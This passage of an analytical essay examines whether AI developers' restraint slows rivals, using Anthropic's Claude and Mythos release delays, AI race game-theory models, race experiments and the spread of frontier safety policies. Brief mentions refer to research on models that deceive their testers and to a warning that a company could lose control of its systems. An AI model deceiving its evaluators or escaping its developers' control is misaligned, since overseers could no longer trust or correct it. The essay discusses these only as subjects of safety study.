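Anthropic made the same choice without any of Google's advantages. In the summer of 2022 it was a start-up of about 50 people and had just finished training its first Claude chatbot. Amodei decided not to release the chatbot, to avoid setting off a race and to allow more time for safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

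In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimated that it had cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Amodei was more definite in February 2026. He said in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that the decision had been very expensive, that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", and that "probably the world gained a few months". The dates fit this estimate. If Claude had set off the race in the summer of 2022, it would have started about three months earlier. Continuing to hold Claude back until March 2023 gained no more time, because ChatGPT was already available.

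Some critics doubt that the world gained even three months. They suspect that OpenAI employees saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly in response. The critic who suggested this called it a best guess and put its probability at only about 30%. If it is true, Anthropic put pressure on its rival merely by building Claude, and keeping it from the public gained less time than Amodei thinks. A public launch would still have sped up the race more, because it would have reached every developer and investor instead of a few people at one company.

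The gain is also uncertain because OpenAI and Google were already working on large models in 2022, and nobody knows whether a launch three months earlier would have brought their next models forward by three months, by less or not at all. Some of what followed ChatGPT was also good for safety. Perrigo points out that the chatbot alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had been describing for years. Postponing a race can therefore also postpone the public concern that leads to regulation.

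#### What the decision cost

Amodei's estimate of the cost assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT if it had come first, which is far from certain. De Freitas and Shazeer's company also launched its chatbots in 2022, and by May 2026 every assistant other than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had less than 5% of the market for apps. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted.

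Claude has never caught up with ChatGPT among consumers. ChatGPT's website still received almost five times as much traffic as Claude's in October 2026, even though Claude's share had risen from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and by the summer of 2026 its revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. It has also done well with software developers. On OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, 30 November was the first day in 2026 when customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

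Anthropic's later success shows that the decision did not ruin the company, though it may still have hurt it. With a large consumer business as well, Anthropic might have grown faster and trained bigger models sooner. But a hit with consumers might also have distracted it from business customers, in which case waiting may have helped.

The benefit to Anthropic's reputation is easier to identify. According to Perrigo, many people concerned about AI safety took the decision to wait as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. Such a reputation can help a small company hire researchers who share its concerns.

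Amodei has an interest in saying that the decision hurt Anthropic and was useful, since this supports Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer. But the main facts do not depend on his account. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT, did not release it, and is still well behind with consumers four years later.

### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held back a model again, this time mainly to prevent misuse. It had Claude Mythos Preview in house in February but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software before others had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

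Anthropic also offered $100 million in credits for using the model. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the programme a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

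Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public on 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. This was nine weeks after the announcement and about four months after Anthropic first had Mythos in house. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Only selected partners got Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. So Anthropic ended the delay for most uses but continued to restrict the hacking abilities that had caused it. It later introduced three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

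#### How far ahead Mythos was

Sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was almost level with Anthropic's Fable 5 in general abilities. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is not the same model as Mythos Preview, but it suggests that Anthropic delayed public access to the most capable AI by two or three months at most, counting from February, and by little more than two weeks, counting from April.

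Anthropic may have had a longer lead in hacking. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Rivals that kept to the trend would have reached the same level around November. They may well have done so sooner, since OpenAI was already close behind in general ability. Willison expected similar abilities to appear elsewhere soon.

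#### What defenders could do with the time

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by the day of the announcement, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These discoveries protect people only once somebody has written and tested a fix and users have installed it, and Anthropic's figure was for flaws found, not flaws fixed. Nine weeks could be enough for a large company that updates its browser automatically, but a hospital or factory running old software might need far longer. Those organisations benefit more from the continuing limits on Fable 5 than from the original delay.

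The restriction works only if access does not leak. Each new partner helps to fix more software but also adds employees who could misuse the model or have their passwords stolen. The partners included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Developers without access still learned from the announcement that a model could find flaws on this scale, much as they had learned from GPT-3 that large language models worked.

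Public release made copying easier. US agencies allege that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. If it did, keeping Mythos-class models from the public until June probably slowed Moonshot down.

#### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave up sales in April and May, when it had an exceptionally strong model and OpenAI was winning customers with GPT-5.5, but it kept its technical lead. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing through the summer. Because Anthropic delayed only the release, its research did not have to slow down.

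In October 2026 Amodei named the delay of Mythos among several decisions that had cost Anthropic a lot and made AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these decisions were expensive, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several of them. For Mythos, one obvious consideration would be legal risk. If criminals had used a new Anthropic model to attack hospitals or banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new restrictions. A developer with no special concern for safety might have waited too, so the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, though it is no less useful.

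### What the four cases can and cannot show

In three of the four cases, someone else released a comparable model before the developer did. Two students published their copy of GPT-2, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Google or Anthropic had released a chatbot. In each case the developer then waited several more weeks or months without gaining any time.

The dates show how long the public waited for a comparable model, not how much the race slowed down. Three extra months without a popular chatbot in 2022 would matter a great deal for safety if they also delayed every later model by three months, but very little if researchers at OpenAI and Google carried on as before. We can't determine which happened because we can't observe what would have followed if Anthropic had released Claude in 2022.

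The cases are also a poor sample. Google and Anthropic both recovered, but a company that held back and then failed would attract less attention, so recovery may look more common than it is. Other delays may never have been made public. The cases aren't independent either, since Amodei was involved in three of them, and Anthropic's leaders had seen how others reacted to GPT-2 before deciding what to do with Claude.

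A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Google and Anthropic both let a rival go first and later overtook it, Google in technical ability and Anthropic in revenue, so letting a rival go first does not always leave a developer permanently behind. Others also sometimes follow a cautious example, as several groups did when they copied OpenAI's 2019 staged release.

But those groups only limited what they published. There is no sign in any of the four cases that a leading rival trained its next model more slowly because another developer was holding back.

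## What game theory and experiments say about how rivals respond

Even so, a leading rival might slow down under other conditions. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of an AI race to work out when restraint would lead a rival to slow down, carry on, or speed up. Their results differ, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about what the developers are competing for and whose mistakes can cause a disaster.

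### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

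A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams with e = 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Its AI works with probability s, so its expected gain is 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so its expected loss is 0.01 × ½. The gain equals the loss at s = ½. Both teams therefore take half the possible precautions, and the chance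 of disaster is 50%.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for the same range of capabilities:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding a third team increases the danger because each team is then less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. Less enmity reduces the danger because beating the rival matters less. More information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. For example, with e = 1 and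 a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of the possible precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that commits to complete safety whatever the other does, but the result follows from the rules of their model. Suppose two teams with e = 1 do not know their capabilities, and team B knows that team A has committed to s = 1. B then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is its own level of safety, so it chooses s to maximize s(1 − s²/2). Because B can now win with less risk, it raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. If B had stayed at 0.5, the chance would have fallen only to 44%, so most of the benefit of A's restraint comes from B's response.

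A also gains from its commitment. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI would be safe if it won. Once B has become more careful, though, A could gain even more by breaking its commitment.

A does much worse if both teams know their capabilities, because B can then take just enough risk to beat A every time. The chance of disaster still falls, from 67% to 17%. In this model, restraint by one team makes everyone safer in either case, but it is worthwhile for that team only when there is uncertainty about who is ahead.

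### When a careful developer shrinks or leaves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. According to a seminar abstract, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), finishing times are partly random, and the chance of disaster depends on how the first firm to finish divided its resources. A disaster does every firm great harm, and if there is none, the first to finish takes the prize.

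Additional rivals give a firm less reason to hurry, because its own speed makes less difference to who wins. But they also give it less reason to be careful, because its recklessness harms it only if it finishes first, which becomes less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

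When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win. The economists also found that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals slow down in response. This agrees with the calculation for team A when neither team knows who is ahead.

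The effect of a careful company leaving the race depends partly on what happens to its resources. If its rivals took over its chips, staff and investors, fewer firms would share the same resources, and the model implies that AGI would arrive later and more safely. If the resources left the industry instead, AGI would arrive later still, but the effect on safety would depend on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources let firms spend more on safety as well as speed, so losing them would cancel some of the benefit of having one fewer firm. Above the critical number, extra resources make a disaster more likely, so it would be better if the company's resources left with it.

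This reasoning assumes that all the firms are equally careful, which a safety-focused developer would dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms are equally likely to finish first. The careful one would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it won, and each of the other two a 20% chance, so the overall risk is 15%. If the careful firm leaves and the others do not change, the risk rises to 20%. Its departure reduces the overall risk only if the others' risk falls by more than a quarter, to below 15%. If the careful firm merely shrinks, and its chance of finishing first drops from a third to a fifth, the others' risk has to fall by more than an eighth.

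In the earlier example, each developer could separately cause a disaster, so having one fewer firm always helped. In the Chicago model, only the first developer to finish can cause a disaster, so a careful firm can also do good by finishing first in place of a less careful firm.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had previously reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a race between two players can be the most dangerous. In this model, each player decides how far to push a technology, and a disaster strikes everyone if any of them crosses an unknown threshold, so only the player that goes furthest affects the danger. A careful player that stops short of the others reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all players go equally far, and the most reckless one determines how far that can be. With more than two players,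 a small step further is less likely to decide the winner, so players have less reason to take it.

Polborn's model fits dangers that appear at a certain level of capability no matter who builds the system, while the Chicago model fits dangers that a developer can reduce by working on safety before it finishes building the system. A careful developer therefore has a better reason to stay in the race if safety research is effective. Otherwise, staying in does little good, and holding back does little good either unless the most reckless rival also holds back.

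### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared restraint by one developer with the same restraint by all. In Gan's example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates, three developers each spend half their computing power on making models more capable. At that rate, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate the programming of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of disaster along the way. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

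| Share of computing power the restrained developer spends on capability | Rivals' share | Chance of disaster if one developer holds back | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The lowest share, 0.06%, would be best for the three developers jointly. If only one adopts it, the chance of disaster falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction all three could achieve together.

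Little of that fall comes from the rivals' response. Each developer contributes a third of the danger in Gan's model, so if one almost stopped and the others carried on at 50%, the chance would fall to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only another four percentage points. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all the benefit comes from the rival's response.

Rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one developer slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Each then has more to lose from a disaster, which favours caution, but the contest among them is also closer, which favours speed. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would have without it, where N is the number of developers, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With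 two developers the multiple is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three developers it is three, and with four it is eight. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times what each company would have without it, so if one developer slowed down slightly, the other two would not respond.

If one developer left altogether, the other two would cut their share from 50% to 11% and the chance of disaster would fall to 53%. But Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so each remaining developer has to take into account more of the danger it creates. This assumption exaggerates the benefit of leaving if each developer actually adds its own danger. Gan also assumes that the rivals do not get the departing developer's chips.

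The model cannot show that competition is why real companies go so fast, because Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the three developers chose to spend 50%. It also fixes safety work at 5% of computing power, so a careful company in the model cannot respond to pressure by improving its safety research instead of slowing down.

Gan also challenges the case for keeping research secret. If all developers published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. This result requires complete and immediate publication by everyone, so it does not show that Anthropic is wrong to keep its capabilities research to itself. A single company that published its own findings would help its rivals without removing their reason to race.

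### Slowing down and waiting for the other

In the models above, each company chooses a course once and keeps to it. Real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and change their minds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by modeling two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

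A firm's profits depend on its own capability and its rival's. Each unit of its own progress raises the logarithm of its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β, where α is greater than β. Fudenberg and Koh found two main equilibria:

- **Racing:** both firms always develop at full speed.
- **Restraint:** when the firms are level at the limit of what is safe, they advance together at speed g. If one falls behind, it catches up at full speed. The leader waits for it, provided that its lead is not too large and it has not gone too far past the safe level.

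Which of them exists depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger in a single number, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual danger does.

| Danger of racing (λ) | Equilibria | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | λ below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and restraint | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
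| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not racing | λ above 1 |

The lower limit is how much more the two firms' profits grow if both race than if both advance at the safe speed. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The upper limit is what one firm gains by racing against a rival that will race anyway. It is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm races. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to hold back while the other races. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma because a firm that expected its rival to hold back would want to do the same.

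Faster safety research makes restraint easier but does not necessarily eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose g, the speed of safety research relative to development, rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Racing firms then pull away from the safe level only a fifth as fast as before, so they gain much less by racing. But the danger also grows more slowly, so they have less to fear from racing. If the danger grows in proportion to the distance from the safe level, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research is almost as fast as development, so the firms still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

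#### Whether a leader should try it

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader with a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safe level, and a follower at 0.10. The example uses the values in the table above, with λ = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.345 on their scale. If it slows to the safe speed but the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to start racing again and its profits are worth 0.340. If the follower also holds back, the same formulas give 0.370.

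A leader that slows down loses about 1.5% of its value if the follower keeps racing and gains about 7% if the follower slows down too. It should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to join in. But if its lead were three times as large, it would do better to keep racing even if the follower were certain to join, because it would give up too much by waiting. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a leader gives up least by slowing down when it is only slightly ahead, as Anthropic was in November 2026.

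All of this assumes that each firm immediately sees how capable the other is. In practice, companies have models that outsiders do not know about. Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between developing a model and deploying it, which let a firm build a secret lead before its rival could respond. Between the two limits, restraint can then fail if the lag is too long. They suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten or remove the lag.

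*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the race is dangerous enough, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, as long as the rival sees it immediately. If the news takes time, each firm would rather wait to confirm that the other has stopped, and if it takes too long, they may never stop. They also race until disaster strikes if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind of firm that never stops. Somewhat faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

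### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people's behaviour in such a race with 338 online participants. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They also earned points:

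| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser did not face this risk.

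These rules strongly reward being slightly ahead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both participants always play Safe, each gets 59 points. If one plays Unsafe just once, that participant wins the race but runs a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. Participants played Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the best predictor they found was the rival's last move. For example, a participant who is level with the rival and has just played Safe might have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next if the rival has also just played Safe. The estimated effect (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002) implies that this chance would be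 about 65% if the rival had just played Unsafe instead.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played Safe, a participant with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded participants' first moves. It also depended on the participant's previous move. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with participants who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

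*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models and up to five players. The models differed widely in how they responded to rivals and to their position in the race, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. These results are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave.

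The participants in the human experiment were individuals playing for small stakes, so applying the results to AI companies is an inference. If companies responded in the same way, a careful leader that visibly slowed down would encourage caution in its rivals, both by setting an example and by letting them fall less far behind. A leader that kept increasing its lead would push them towards taking risks, however careful it was. A careful company that dropped back would put less pressure on those ahead but more on itself. Google came under that kind of pressure after ChatGPT's launch.

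In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when it has a close and visible rival, so a careful leader that lets others catch up may find it harder to stay careful. Whether a smaller gap is safer on balance depends on whether the leader or those trying to catch up pose the greater danger.

### How well the assumptions fit

Most of these models assume that one developer wins a single prize. So far, though, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have large businesses, and the lead in capability keeps changing hands. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing players and lets the size of the prize vary. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so a smaller W leaves less to gain from taking risks to win.

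Even if only one developer can win, a short delay need not reduce a developer's chances much. Gan assumes that each month's head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. At that rate, a developer that fell six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would see its chance of winning drop from 33% to 31%. The drop would be far larger if self-improving AI turned a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. People who expect this are right to think that a delay matters more than past market shares suggest.

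The assumption that developers are equally careful matters most for the decision to leave. Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about how much safer it is than its rivals, and no model can settle that. In the experiment, participants' caution also depended partly on what their rivals did, so a developer that is careful while it leads may not stay careful if it falls behind.

In the formal models, a disaster hurts every developer equally, whoever causes it. That assumption is reasonable for human extinction but not for smaller accidents. After a breach like OpenAI's in July 2026, the company responsible can expect lawsuits and lost customers, which gives it a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from a disaster, and proposes making them liable for it. In the experiment,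 a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, so it did not test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone.

The models also assume that developers care only about their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to society. A safety-focused developer claims to do this, so it may hold back when a company interested only in profit would race. Its rivals may not share that motive, so the models are more useful for predicting how they will respond than for deciding what the developer should do.

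Whether it helps developers to know more about each other depends on the model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps sustain restraint. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to check whether a rival is still holding back and respond if it is not. AI companies can observe each other's released models but not their internal ones or their training schedules. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has good reason to let outsiders verify that it has slowed down itself, even though the inspection may also reveal how close the race is.

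## The case for leading in order to raise safety standards elsewhere

A developer that gives up its position may also lose the chance to influence rivals by example. Anthropic considers that influence one of its main reasons to exist. Amodei traces the company's founding to a theory that one careful developer could make everyone's models safer, so AI would pose less overall risk than if Anthropic did not exist.

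### How the race to the top works

Amodei expects that when Anthropic adopts a practice that makes its models safer, people whom every developer wants to win over, such as job candidates, customers and journalists, will reward it. Rivals will then see what they are losing and adopt the practice too. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to plan it. He also expects Anthropic to help more directly, by publishing safety methods that others can use and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

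Amodei's main example is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei does not say what X was or which companies changed, so outsiders cannot check the example. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it makes candidates seem to care more about safety than they do. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices, and the rival may get a false impression of why it lost them. A rival that loses candidates over X can also choose between adopting X in full and publishing a document that merely sounds like X.

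Amodei has made stronger and weaker claims about how much the strategy depends on leading. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. Calvin had also criticised Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. A month later, Amodei conceded that the strategy also works from behind, though less powerfully.

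A company can be at the frontier without being first. For the recruiting mechanism to work, Anthropic has to hire people its rivals also want, so it needs models and salaries good enough to attract them. A lead of a few weeks probably makes little difference to someone choosing an employer for several years.

### Research, money and talent

Anthropic also wants to be at the frontier because it thinks safety research requires it. In a 2023 statement on AI safety, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It has regularly published safety research that it hopes will help other developers.

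This is a good reason to have access to strong models but a weak reason to be first. A researcher studying how models deceive their testers would lose little by using a model a few weeks behind the best. Outsiders can also download open-weight models that are only about four months behind and examine their inner workings.

Some research requires a developer's cooperation. To find out how training produces a dangerous trait, researchers have to vary the training, which is very expensive for the largest models. Outsiders also cannot study a model they do not know about. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Embedded evaluators could do some of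 this research without building a frontier model, but only if a developer gives them access.

The financial argument is stronger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He announced in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to this work. At its mid-2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in little more than a day. If it spent 1% of its revenue on safety research, it would spend $650 million a year.

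A developer needs to be near the front to earn that much, but not first. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to July 2026, even though OpenAI or Google had the highest-scoring model for most of that year. The money helps safety only if the company spends it on safety, and Anthropic has to spend heavily on chips and training to keep earning it.

Developers don't need to be in first place to attract talent either. Holding back Claude in 2022 probably helped Anthropic recruit people who shared its concerns, and it may even have recruited too many of them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, sees some benefit in having many safety-minded colleagues but worries that the company employs too much of the field's talent. Researchers who work in one place may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer,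 and some might do more good in governments, non-profits or other AI companies. Carlsmith joined anyway because he thought his work would be more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere.

### Which safety practices have spread

If the race to the top works, other developers should have voluntarily adopted Anthropic's practices. The best-documented case is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, which introduced it in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI published its own in December.

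Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to an earlier edition of the review, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy. METR checked these policies for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development.

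| Developer | First policy | Elements included by December 2025 (out of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, just before the Seoul summit | 9 |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | 7 |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 5 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 |
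| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 |
| Nvidia | By December 2025 | 5 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide the best evidence of copying, because they published their policies before the Seoul commitments. But they may have had other reasons for publishing them. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, so both companies knew governments were paying attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also credits experts in universities and governments with helping to develop the idea behind such policies.

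The other nine companies published their policies after the Seoul summit, five of them in the month of the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by then, and its full framework is dated 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of developers' safety practices. A promise to governments explains this timing better than competition for recruits does. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, because it had shown governments that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business.

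Anthropic was not leading when it set this example. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available in September 2023, and no Anthropic model topped Epoch AI's index between December 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic's clearest success in raising standards therefore came when it was near the front. METR had the idea without building any models, but it needed a developer willing to adopt it first.

The policies vary in quality. Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory outputs instead of concentrating on catastrophes, and Amazon's and xAI's lack conditions for halting development. But Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, which METR does not list among the threats in Anthropic's policy at the time, so a company that follows another's example can improve on it. Even a policy with all nine elements can be vague or easy to change, and Anthropic has since weakened its own.

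The practice has spread least in China. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu among six companies that made the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Competition for recruits is unlikely to change this, because few candidates choose between Anthropic and a Chinese developer.

California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that adopts one may simply be obeying the law.

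Protections against biological weapons also spread quickly among the leading developers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help amateurs make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. But OpenAI's policy already required strong safeguards for any model that reached its "High" threshold, so it might have acted the same way without Anthropic's example. If OpenAI adopted that policy partly because Anthropic had one, Anthropic's example still helped, though less directly.

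It is too early to judge the more recent practice of embedding evaluators. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to work with embedded evaluators and has since begun doing so. The White House accord, signed at the end of that month, called for similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI or Google now lets evaluators in, it will be hard to tell whether it is copying Anthropic or keeping a promise to the president.

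*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, the practices that have spread require a company to slow down only if its tests reveal a serious danger. Rivals have more reason not to copy a practice that always delays them, such as a long wait before each training run.

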